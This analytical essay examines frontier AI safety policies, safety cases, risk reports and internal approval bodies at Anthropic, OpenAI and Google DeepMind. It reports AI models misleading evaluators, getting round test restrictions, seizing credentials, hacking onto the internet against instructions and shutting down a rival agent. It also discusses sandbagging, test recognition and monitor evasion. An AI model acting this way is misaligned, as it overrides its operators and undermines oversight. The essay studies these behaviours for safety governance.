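OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have competitor clauses. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI said that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, it "may adjust" its own requirements. It would first have to confirm that the risk had changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully add to the overall danger. It would also have to announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework was vaguer. In it, the company recommended some safeguards to the whole industry and said that its own adoption of them "may depend on" whether others adopted similar ones.

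Anthropic's older clause worked much like OpenAI's. Anthropic said that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", and promised in that case to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own, and to press the US government to act. OpenAI's clause was stricter in one respect, because it also required OpenAI to stay above the rival's standard, though this requires little if the rival has hardly any safeguards.

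Williams and Freund describe the old policy as starting from strong safeguards that Anthropic could lower if others fell short, and Version 3 as starting from weaker safeguards that Anthropic will strengthen if others do the same or if it has a clear lead. This change matters most when nobody knows what a rival is doing. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it "will not have enough information" to tell whether one of the situations in Appendix A applies. OpenAI's clause keeps the safeguards in place when the company is unsure about a rival, whereas Appendix A doesn't require Anthropic to delay. Anthropic's older policy took the opposite approach to doubt about its own models, treating an unclear test result as a crossed threshold.

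### Reaching a threshold unprepared

Suppose a successor to Heron, the imaginary model from earlier, crosses the threshold for automated AI research. Its developer needs nine more months to protect the weights properly. In one case, the nearest rival is a year behind. In the other, the developer is two months behind a rival that has already released an equivalent model with weak safeguards.

| Framework | Rival a year behind | Rival two months ahead, with weak safeguards |
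|---|---|---|
| RSP 2.2 | Find temporary measures that protect equally well, or withdraw the model and stop training others like it | The same, unless the company chooses to lower its safeguards, acknowledges the overall risk and lobbies for regulation |
| RSP 3.4 | Delay development and release until there is a strong argument that the risk is contained | No duty to delay. Carry out the company's own plans and report the risk. The board and LTBT must approve if the rival's risk is a major part of the case |
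| OpenAI, version 2 | At High, no release without safeguards. At Critical, safeguards during development too | The same, unless OpenAI confirms that the rival's release has changed the risk and meets its other conditions |

In version 2.2, Anthropic spelled out the steps only for missing ASL-3 safeguards. The threshold in the first row called for at least ASL-4 security, so the row assumes the same steps apply one level up. OpenAI's row may soon be out of date because the company is rewriting its framework.

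With a year's lead, all three frameworks would require the developer to hold the model back, and it would still be three months ahead when it finished the work. With a six-month lead, version 3.4 would differ from the other two because its duty to delay would end once the developer no longer believed it had a significant lead, which could be well before the security was ready. Anthropic has not said how many months make a lead significant.

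Because its rival is careless, the developer that is two months behind has no duty to delay under version 3.4. If the rival had strong safeguards, the developer would have to match them before proceeding. This has some logic, since a second poorly protected model adds less danger than the first did. But a second set of badly protected weights also gives thieves a second target, and a single careless company is enough to release Anthropic from the duty to match the careful ones. Mowshowitz points out that Appendix A omits this situation, though he considers it the most likely. Williams and Freund add that nobody can tell whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to carry out even the plans it has promised to follow regardless of its rivals.

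### The argument over the broken promise

Anthropic had two main reasons for the rewrite. Pausing alone would put it at a competitive disadvantage, and the burdensome consequences of crossing a threshold gave it a motive not to find that one had been crossed. In version 3.0, Anthropic acknowledged that the competitive problem "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It therefore gave up the promise before a rival had forced the choice. That is better than doing so halfway through a dangerous release, but it leaves outsiders with no real case to test the argument against.

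Williams and Freund report that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, stressed how much effort ASL-3 had taken and argued that RAND's SL5, the level above SL4, was not currently possible. If he is right, a company that promises to stop until it reaches SL5 is committing to stop indefinitely.

Williams and Freund at first reacted badly to the rewrite but later came to accept it. They think Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise and use the footnote when the time came, which would tempt it to argue that its own contribution to the danger was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and publish more about the risks. They prefer the last option because they think honesty about constraints is better than commitments that a company won't follow.

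They support the change but still think it makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because breaking an explicit promise would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps the attention of regulators. A report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies the release anyway won't provoke the same reaction. They also suggest promises that Anthropic could easily have made whatever its rivals did, such as a minimum number of staff for the roadmap goals, or board approval for any release above a set level of capability.

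Mowshowitz accepts that honesty was the right course once Anthropic had decided not to keep its word, and he thanks the company for saying so in advance. In his view, Anthropic had a duty to admit that it was breaking a promise, but admitting it does not cancel the consequences. Writing as thezvi in an earlier post, also titled *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he argues that Anthropic "importantly broke promises, that people relied upon", and that this makes it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another in future.

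The footnote partly supports Anthropic's defence, because it warned that the company might lower its safeguards if a rival fell short. But the summary of version 2.2 opens with "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards, while the exception appears twelve pages into the main text, attached to a sentence about how the company changes its policy. In version 3.0, Anthropic described the old policy as a commitment made "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". Williams and Freund also find that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it. Mowshowitz therefore has the stronger argument about the past. The case for the new design is stronger as a forecast, because if Anthropic was never going to pause alone, people who plan around its behaviour are better off knowing that.

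It also matters what other companies copy from Anthropic. If they copy the roadmap and the risk reports, the public will know more than it did. Williams and Freund see a real danger that companies will copy only the weaker commitments, in which case Anthropic's candour will have made the industry's rules worse.

### One roadmap goal, from target to result

The roadmap's dated goals make it possible to check at least part of the new design. On 19 February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons classifiers. The method had to do at least as well as all the hundreds of participants combined in its bug bounty, which paid outsiders for the flaws they found. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" of meeting the 1 January 2027 deadline because the task was a research problem. *Previous goals*, its archive of items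 taken off the roadmap, lists the goal as completed on 6 October 2026, about twelve weeks early.

Anthropic built an automated system that searches for jailbreaks and compared it with bounties the company ran between 20 April and 11 September. The comparison used eight questions that a classifier should block and three generations of classifier, giving 24 question-classifier pairs. The system's result beat the best human submission in 23 pairs and tied in one. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks or months.

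This counts in favour of the roadmap, because Anthropic wrote down the test eight months earlier, could have failed it, and published figures when it passed. But the evidence is narrower than the goal. Beating the best submission on eight questions is a fair substitute for beating the whole group, but it does not show that the system finds as wide a variety of jailbreaks as hundreds of people do. The published result also covers only biological weapons classifiers, although the goal included chemical ones. Anthropic designed, ran and graded the comparison itself, and has not yet published the fuller account it promised. It wanted the system to help it stay ahead of state-sponsored teams, who may be much better than bounty hunters. Finding weaknesses faster also makes the model safer only if Anthropic fixes them.

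Other goals went less smoothly, according to Anthropic's log of changes to the roadmap. On 5 May, the company moved the deadline for the first phase of an experiment in extreme security from 15 May to 30 September because it wanted the staff for other security work. In October it reported that it had "broadly achieved" the substance of this goal but had put little work into the physical controls.

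Anthropic had set a 1 October deadline for a goal on keeping its models in line with Claude's Constitution, the document describing how it wants Claude to behave. It retired the goal on 19 October. Anthropic said it had challenged its own alignment arguments less extensively than it had intended. It had also stopped routinely checking its training data against the constitution, because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed. Under the older design, staff could have pointed to an unmet requirement. Here the company changed its list of goals and explained why, which lets outsiders see the shortfall but attaches no consequence to it.

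The November determination also came sooner than Anthropic had planned for. Anthropic had thought that automated AI research might arrive as soon as early 2027, and expected to have achieved most of its goals by then. When it declared the threshold met on 10 November, the red-teaming system was ready, but the deadline for comprehensive records of AI development was still seven weeks away, and the deadline for its broad programme of security improvements was July 2027.

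### Whether the rules loosened as models came closer

Anthropic has put nine versions of the RSP into effect, including four amendments made within 134 days of version 3.0. The table lists the changes alongside the models of the time.

| Version and date | Main changes | Models at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 15 October 2024 | An ability to copy itself and survive without human help leads to further tests instead of automatically triggering stronger safeguards. A threshold for AI research is added | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had already assessed |
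| 2.1, 31 March 2025 | No more promise to define tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one. New threshold for state weapons programmes | Claude Opus 4, the first model with ASL-3 safeguards, less than two months from release |
| 2.2, 14 May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to cover sophisticated insiders | Opus 4, eight days from release |
| 3.0, 24 February 2026 | The promise to pause and the lower AI research threshold go. The roadmap and risk reports arrive | Opus 4.6, for which Anthropic was finding the lower threshold hard to rule out |
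| 3.1, 2 April 2026 | The AI research threshold refers to progress in capabilities, not researchers' productivity | Opus 4.6, released in February |
| 3.2, 29 April 2026 | The LTBT can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | |
| 3.3, 26 May 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel weapons | Opus 5.5, which Anthropic placed below the threshold in September |
| 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Steady or slowing progress does not meet the AI research threshold, however much AI contributes. Fewer staff need to receive unredacted risk reports | Models that, in METR's later view, had plausibly passed an early warning threshold by 15 July |

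Several of the changes made a requirement lighter or harder to trigger just as it was about to matter. The clearest example is the insider exclusion of May 2025. Anthropic argued that the weapons danger came from large numbers of people reaching an unguarded model, and that a widely shared jailbreak would make this happen more easily than a theft would. The argument is reasonable, but the company accepted it eight days before its first ASL-3 release. Version 3.0 removed the lower AI research threshold two weeks after Anthropic had reported how difficult it was becoming to rule out that a model had reached it.

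The new definition of novel weapons makes the threshold easier to reach in one respect and harder in another. Version 3.0 referred to weapons that could do damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19, and the current text also includes weapons with merely comparable effects. But a model previously only had to "significantly help", and it must now be able to substitute for one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. A model that made such a team much faster without replacing the specialist could have crossed the old threshold but would not cross the new one.

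Timing alone can't show that Anthropic was making things easier for itself. Staff tend to find flaws in a definition when a model is close enough that they have to apply it, so an honest company would also make many of its corrections late. Some of the changes were also inconvenient for Anthropic, above all the LTBT's new powers over outside review. A company could remove much of the suspicion by applying each amendment only to models it starts training afterwards. Anthropic has no such rule, and can publish a new version on the day it takes effect.

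The November determination is the best evidence against the suspicion. Anthropic had narrowed the AI research threshold twice that year and still declared it met, in documents meant for investors. This fits its argument that a company will more readily report crossing a threshold when the report does not force it to stop. In exchange for that candour, Anthropic gave up the version 2.2 requirement that it have security that could withstand state attackers before carrying on.

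## Making the written case that a model is safe enough

Anthropic's policy once listed required safeguards, but since February 2026 it has relied on "a strong argument" that the danger is contained. It therefore matters more how a company writes such an argument and whether anyone can check it. Frontier developers make the case in three kinds of document: system cards, risk reports and safety cases. Their contents overlap, but they support different decisions.

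### What each document is for

A system card comes out with the model it covers and supports the decision to release that model with a particular set of safeguards. Much of the reasoning relies on comparing the new model with the previous one, which works for small improvements but can miss the point at which they add up to a dangerous ability. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi complains that Anthropic reported rising biology scores for Claude Mythos 5.2 without making clear what score would have crossed the next threshold. He still agrees that the model did not cross that threshold, and thinks this informal method usually leads to good decisions.

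A risk report covers all of a company's current models, including those that only its staff use, so it supports the decision to keep using and developing them under the present safeguards. According to thezvi's summary of version 3.0 of the RSP, Anthropic's reports should contain threat models, evidence, mitigations and reviews of past decisions. Anthropic should also be candid in them about a model's absolute risk, even when the model adds little to the risk that rivals' models already pose. This coverage suits misalignment, because a model with bad aims could do damage inside the company months before release. In a June progress report, METR (2026) called periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising for this risk than assessments of one model at its public release.

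A safety case supports a single decision about a system in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to development, including training and fine-tuning, as well as to deployment.

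A safety case depends heavily on how the model will be used. Suppose Heron's developer wants 200 of its engineers to write code with Heron for three months. The top claim is that this use is safe enough. Two claims support it: Heron probably can't carry out a serious attack on the company's systems, and monitoring would catch an attempt in time. Test results support each of these claims. A reviewer can challenge a specific part of the case, for example by showing that the monitoring tests used only clumsy attacks. The same case would not justify publishing Heron's weights, because the developer could not monitor what strangers did with them.

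*Safety Cases*, written by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues for the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that safety cases can help show decision-makers that a system is safe and help companies meet the Seoul commitments. It also lists open research questions about how to construct them. Anthropic's risk reports come close to this format, since they break a conclusion about risk into claims and give evidence for each.

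### Practising on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic began writing these arguments before its policy required them. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the models the company had deployed by summer 2025, as practice for later obligations. It put the risk that a model's own misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". Two Anthropic colleagues and METR reviewed the pilot.

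The sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026, although Anthropic had judged that the model fell short of the threshold requiring such a case. According to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*, the main worry was that AI developers and governments might come to rely on models to write large amounts of critical code, and that a misaligned model could then plant security flaws in it or manipulate decisions.

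Opus 4.6 had misbehaved in small ways. In rare cases it sent unauthorised emails to finish a task, and during internal trials it aggressively acquired authentication tokens, the credentials that give access to accounts and systems. Anthropic attributed this to the model trying to complete its objective by any available means and thought prompting could correct it. It rated the overall risk "very low but not negligible".

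That explanation is plausible, and a model that takes credentials to finish its work is less worrying than one with a hidden plan. But the company's security has to stop both from taking credentials.

METR (2026) found the report's reasoning weak in places and thought that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results. METR reviewed the 11 February version of the report and then a revision it received on 3 March, and it expected Anthropic to update the public text to match. It also checked the report against its own measurement of the length of task that Opus 4.6 could complete, and against early results from tests it had not released.

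### The August 2026 argument on misalignment

Anthropic published its next full risk report on 14 August 2026. The misalignment section deals mainly with two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, an unreleased model that staff were using internally. The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had based its argument on prior expectations about the company's models and on an alignment assessment, a set of tests and investigations looking for bad aims. The August edition of the *Risk Report* (2026) divides the argument into eight claims and relies mainly on six of them.

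| Claim | Anthropic's wording | Main kind of support |
|---|---|---|
| Models have strong covert capabilities | Unlikely | Tests of what the models can do |
| Known misalignment causes harm | Expected harm is low | Misbehaviour that Anthropic has already seen |
| Models have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed | Very unlikely | Earlier models, training experiments, the training process and the alignment assessment |
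| Models have severe misalignment that appears only in certain situations and that nobody has noticed | Expected harm is low | Searches for such behaviour |
| Safeguards prevent catastrophe from known or situation-dependent misalignment | Likely | Monitoring and blocking measures |
| Safeguards prevent catastrophe from unnoticed pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely | The same measures |

The other two claims concern the scope of the argument. Anthropic claims that it has considered enough of the ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe, and that there is little risk of someone deliberately making a model misaligned.

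Covert capabilities matter because a model with bad aims is much less dangerous if it can't hide its harmful acts. Expected harm is the chance of damage multiplied by its size, so known misbehaviour can be fairly common and still score low if each instance does little damage. Pervasive misalignment would affect a model's behaviour nearly everywhere, while situation-dependent misalignment might appear only under pressure or on one kind of task, which would make it easier to miss.

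Anthropic gives four reasons for thinking that unnoticed pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. It considers the problem "unlikely" given its experience with earlier models, and "somewhat unlikely" given its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial. It also considers it "somewhat unlikely" that the actual training of these models produced such misalignment, and "unlikely" given what the alignment assessment found. The February edition made a similar argument from experiments, citing how hard it was to produce coherently or subtly misaligned models for research. This is useful evidence, although aims that arise by accident may look different from aims that researchers try to instil.

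In its claims about safeguards, Anthropic distinguishes several routes to harm. One is diffuse sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does slightly worse work across many tasks so that no single failure attracts attention. Anthropic also separates harms it could reverse from those it could not. It considers catastrophe less likely through outside customers' use than through its own staff's.

The safeguards are weakest against the problem that Anthropic considers least probable, a model with pervasive bad aims that nobody has noticed. Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe in that case, so the argument depends heavily on the four reasons for believing that no such model exists.

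Anthropic lists four limitations:

- models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes;
- their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale;
- they might recognise tests more often than it believes;
- situation-dependent misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

If a developer underestimated a model's covert capabilities, several claims would be undermined at once, because the model would be more likely both to pass the alignment assessment and to evade the monitoring.

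### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic raised its overall rating of misalignment risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August, though it said the evidence could still plausibly support the lower rating. According to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*, a Japanese trade-press article, behaviour in deliberately extreme tests prompted the change. Mythos 5 had misled evaluators or users about the quality of its work and tried to get round test-environment restrictions. When several Claude agents shared a workspace and competed for resources, it shut down a rival agent. Results from cybersecurity tests also contributed, and there was more concern than before that a model might make its actions harder for monitoring systems to detect.

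These are the ratings since the pilot:

| Date | Models | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models deployed by summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Low |

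The risk clearly rose, but the ratings don't show by how much. "Very low" might mean one chance in a hundred thousand or one in a thousand, and the April rating shows that the risk can grow and still be called "very low". Anthropic also said in the April update that it would have to speed up its work on mitigations "if we are to keep risks low", but a reader can't tell how close to the limit the company thought it was.

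Anthropic says its risk reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but verbal ratings do this only loosely. Two people who agree that a risk is "low" may have estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred without knowing it. A reasonable defence of using words is that nobody has data on how often AI models cause catastrophes, so an estimate of 0.3% would look like a measurement when it was a judgement. A wide range would avoid much of that problem. If Anthropic put the risk between 0.1% and 1%, a reviewer could answer that 3% was more likely, and both could later see how far the next estimate had moved.

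### How several "unlikely" claims combine

Anthropic gives four reasons for ruling out pervasive misalignment that has gone unnoticed. Together they support a stronger conclusion than any of them does alone, provided they are independent. The combined case is much weaker if a single mistake could undermine all four.

The following calculation is an illustration, and its numbers are not Anthropic's. Suppose a model really does have severe, pervasive misalignment. Take 10% as the chance that the record of earlier models would look reassuring anyway, and the same for the alignment assessment. Take 30% for the training experiments and 30% for the examination of the training process. If the four are independent, the chance that all of them mislead the company is:

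0.10 × 0.30 × 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.0009, or about 1 in 1,100

Now suppose that a shared cause, with probability s, would make all four lines of evidence misleading. Each line's overall chance of misleading the company stays at p, so its chance when the shared cause is absent falls to (p − s)/(1 − s). The chance that all four mislead is then s plus (1 − s) times the product of the four reduced chances.

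| Chance of a shared cause | Chance that all four mislead | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.09% | 1 in 1,100 |
| 1% | 1.1% | 1 in 93 |
| 5% | 5.0% | 1 in 20 |
| 10% | 10% | 1 in 10 |

A 5% chance of a shared cause makes the combined failure about 56 times as likely, even though each line of evidence is as strong as before. Once s exceeds a very small value, the shared cause accounts for almost all of the probability of combined failure. These figures are not the probability that the model is misaligned, which depends on how common misaligned models were to begin with.

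Someone writing a safety case can gain more by looking for shared causes that could make several of its arguments fail together than by adding another argument. A reviewer would want to know what single fact, if true, would make most of the evidence worthless.

### Models that recognise tests

The most obvious possible shared cause is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested will pass the alignment assessment. If its predecessors did the same, their records will also look better than they should. Researchers might also misjudge their deliberately misaligned models if they use similar tests to check whether those models learned the bad aims.

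Adding more tests or making them harder doesn't fix this if the model recognises those tests too. Developers can make tests look more like ordinary work. They can also examine behaviour during real use, but real use rarely gives the model a chance to take the extreme actions that the tests are meant to provoke.

Tests can also mislead when the model isn't trying to deceive anyone. *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* (Ryan) reports on a November 2026 post in which Anthropic wrote that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". Results can change with the order of the answer options or with whether the questions are multiple-choice or open. Anthropic recommends checking AI graders against human experts, testing long conversations as well as single prompts, and reporting statistical uncertainty. If a safety case quotes a test score without these details, its reviewers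 have little basis for judging the score.

### Relying on earlier models' records

Developers can reasonably learn from their past models, which provide their only long record of real use, but there are few of them. Laplace's rule of succession, which predicts the next case from a run of earlier ones, gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) for a first failure after n successes. After ten models with clean records, the chance that the next one would fail is 1 in 12, or about 8%. Getting down to 1% would take 98 clean models. The rule also treats the new model as similar to the old ones, which is doubtful when the new model is much more capable.

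The records may also be incomplete. In July 2026, after searching roughly 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth incident that the search had missed, which dated from January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR, about six months after publishing the sabotage report on Opus 4.6. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that were flagged, and found no further cases of similar or worse severity.

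How much the incidents count against the models is debatable. In all four, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a critic's complaint about a letter to Congress in which Anthropic blamed the misconfiguration and denied that the incidents were evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked back the letter, and chief executive Dario Amodei has since agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. A developer that argues from its models' good record also decides which incidents belong on that record, so an outside reviewer should see the incidents themselves as well as the company's count.

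### METR's review of the August argument

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is METR's assessment, published on 20 October. According to thezvi, it questions the methodology but affirms that the risk is low. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but its feedback led only to minor changes, mostly to wording, and METR kept all of its conclusions.

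Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Reviewers working this way can judge whether the conclusions follow from the evidence presented, but not whether Anthropic described that evidence correctly or left out contrary evidence. METR had much more information when it reviewed the same report's section on AI research, because Anthropic shared extensive non-public data.

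METR's agreement with the conclusion is reassuring about the models that Anthropic had in July. It is weaker evidence that the method is sound, because a reviewer may believe that today's models are fairly safe for reasons that the company's argument does not establish. This will matter more with later models. If Anthropic reuses the same form of argument for a model whose safety is in doubt, METR's general impression of it will no longer make up for gaps in the written case.

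thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, had been sceptical of periodic risk reports but changed his mind after reading this one, because Anthropic disclosed alarming details that it could have kept to itself. His favourable view assumes that the company is not silently leaving out the worst of them.

### OpenAI's safety cases for continued training

OpenAI has moved the written case to an earlier stage. In September 2026 it set out guidelines for making safety cases before frontier training continues, and admitted that they fall short of practice in aviation and nuclear power.

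Asking for a case at this point covers models like the one that broke into Hugging Face, but the case is harder to write than one for releasing a finished model, because further training will change the model while the case is in force. Test results from the start of a training run may not hold three weeks later. A convincing case would have to show that OpenAI's monitoring and containment can handle a model more capable than the one its staff have tested. It would also have to set a limit, such as a test score or a period of training, after which staff must make the case again.

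In older industries such as aviation, engineers can run a part until it breaks, count the failures and calculate how often to expect them in service. They then submit their evidence to a regulator that can refuse to certify the aircraft. AI developers have no comparable failure rates for misaligned models. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* proposes safety cases for both self-regulation and government regulation, but a regulator could reject one only under government regulation.

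## Deciding who inside the company can approve or stop a model

Until a regulator can reject a safety case, only the developer's own staff and directors can. Some of them only advise, some must approve a model before it moves forward, and some hear about the decision afterwards. The Hugging Face break-in showed that they need to act well before release.

OpenAI had more than one such case in July 2026. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, the company also pulled back an unreleased model that had ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them publicly. Staff are also a risk, because evaluators often work with versions of a model that have no guardrails, and a malicious employee could use one to mount a cyberattack.

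### The path of a decision at OpenAI

In November 2026, OpenAI described safety reviews that cover both the model and its safeguards, with one review before each kind of deployment. The table draws on a Japanese news account of these arrangements, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

| Stage | What the model can reach | What OpenAI does before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
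| Research | Sealed-off systems without live internet access | Tests the model's alignment and how easily monitors can spot bad behaviour. Adds the same misuse classifiers that protect public versions |
| Internal deployment | The internet, OpenAI's Slack messages, its source code and its infrastructure | Runs more alignment and safety tests and goes back over alerts from staff use. Outsiders test the most capable models |
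| External deployment | A much wider range of users, tasks and settings | Continues to look for misuse and misbehaviour after release |

Most frameworks used to lack a review before internal deployment. OpenAI treats internal deployment as a major change in risk because a model that has left the sandbox can act directly on the systems OpenAI uses to build and run its products. In its review, OpenAI tests for particular failures, such as getting round security restrictions. It also replays records of real work from Codex, its programming assistant, to see how the new model would have behaved.

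Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from several departments, recommends what safeguards a model needs. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group reads one report on whether the model has crossed a threshold and another on how well its safeguards work, then judges how much risk remains. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group and can reject its advice. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees these decisions and can delay a release.

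The board's role used to sound stronger. MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023) reported that directors would have a veto over decisions to develop or deploy a model. The current framework gives the committee "oversight" instead. The board can still reverse a decision, but it has to learn enough about the model in time to judge whether it should.

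It is also unclear which decisions reach either body. In its November account, OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet its legal duties, is similarly loose about timing and says risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle". A committee of executives probably doesn't need to see every small model that moves out of a sandbox, but another company copying this arrangement would do better to list the moves that always require the group's advice.

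The power to stop a model is separate from the power to approve one, and OpenAI has partly automated it in research. If monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, the system halts the job and alerts security staff. A central control system can also cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, regardless of what code the researchers have written.

People took longer to stop a training job in September 2026, when an agent used a flaw in the network's address system to send a question to an external chatbot. Monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began checking 3 minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours. If most of that time was spent deciding whether to stop the job, a faster off switch would have saved little time.

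Managers can also hold work back. After the Hugging Face break-in, Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said staff would be "unable to proceed with their workloads" until training runs met the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

### Anthropic's two approvers

Anthropic's formal approval procedure centres on the risk report, which may cover several models. Under the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its specialists draft the report and their colleagues check it for gaps and weak methods. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then receive the draft and the criticism, and make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans that depend on it. The officer also approves relevant decisions about individual models, reviews major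 contracts, and rules on how to interpret the policy.

The board and the LTBT normally receive the report after the two executives have approved it. They can veto the decision only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk from rivals' models. They receive the internal criticism along with the conclusion, which is sensible because directors who see only a finished report may not know that anyone disagreed with it. Anthropic must also brief the LTBT regularly on training, tests and safeguards.

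Anthropic's policy requires both executives to approve a decision, which appears to let either one block it. But the policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them, and it does not specify who appoints the officer. Unless the board protects the post, the chief executive could presumably replace an officer who refused to approve a report.

Anthropic's risk reports cover internal models whose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those in an earlier report. At a minimum, this includes any model that does large-scale, fully autonomous research. But Anthropic can start using such a model between reports, as long as the next report explains how the company made that decision and whether it still looks reasonable. This gives executives a reason to keep good records, but the wider review comes after the model is already in use. OpenAI's sequence is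 better in this respect, if its reviews are more than a formality.

### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind bases its approvals on safety cases. Its February 2025 framework named several internal councils, including an AGI Safety Council, that would review and approve the company's response when a model triggered an early warning. In September 2025, the company extended safety case reviews to large-scale internal deployment of models with advanced AI research abilities, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*. This rule is narrower than OpenAI's and might not cover a small internal trial, or staff use of a model that is dangerous mainly for its hacking ability.

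The table sets out the formal powers at all three companies.

| Body | Power | Who appoints it | Who can overrule it | Internal deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Safety Advisory Group | Advises on safeguards | OpenAI's leadership | OpenAI's leadership | Yes, though its review is not automatic |
| OpenAI: chief executive or delegate | Decides | The board | The board | Yes |
| OpenAI: Safety and Security Committee | Oversees, and can delay a release | The Foundation's board | Nobody below the board | Yes, as overseer |
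| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Officer | Approves jointly with the chief executive | Not specified in the policy | No procedure for disagreement | Yes |
| Anthropic: chief executive | Approves jointly with the officer | The board | The board | Yes |
| Anthropic: board and LTBT | Veto risk reports that rely heavily on rivals' risk; otherwise informed | The LTBT can elect most directors; trustees choose their successors | Nobody inside the company | Through risk reports, often afterwards |
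| Google DeepMind: internal councils | Review and approve | Google | Presumably Google's management | Large-scale use of models with advanced AI research abilities |

These bodies may also have to decide before outsiders have finished testing. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one company said that outside safety tests ended only after broad internal deployment. Another said it had completed external tests of scheming, cyber-offence and situational awareness (a model's understanding of its own circumstances) before such deployment, but not its other external tests.

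### How staff can raise concerns

The people most likely to notice that a safeguard has failed are usually several levels below anyone in that table. Anthropic lets staff report suspected breaches of its policy, anonymously or by name, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint concerns the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. In March 2026, Anthropic published an update that added more channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach.

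Anthropic also promises protection from retaliation to people who make reports. It says it will not use non-disparagement terms, which forbid criticism of a company, to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. At least 200 employees must receive the full text of each risk report, so they can notice if the public version omits something important.

Any OpenAI employee can report a suspected breach of the Preparedness Framework through the company's Raising Concerns Policy. 日本時事新聞 reports that any employee can also propose disclosing a safety incident, and that the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) decides if people disagree. But the SAG may have recommended the safeguards that failed, so someone outside the group, such as a director, would be a better judge of whether to publicise the failure.

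OpenAI employees may also be able to go to the outside assessors working inside the company, but with little confidentiality. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts assessors from Apollo Research, one of the four organisations involved, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to more employees.

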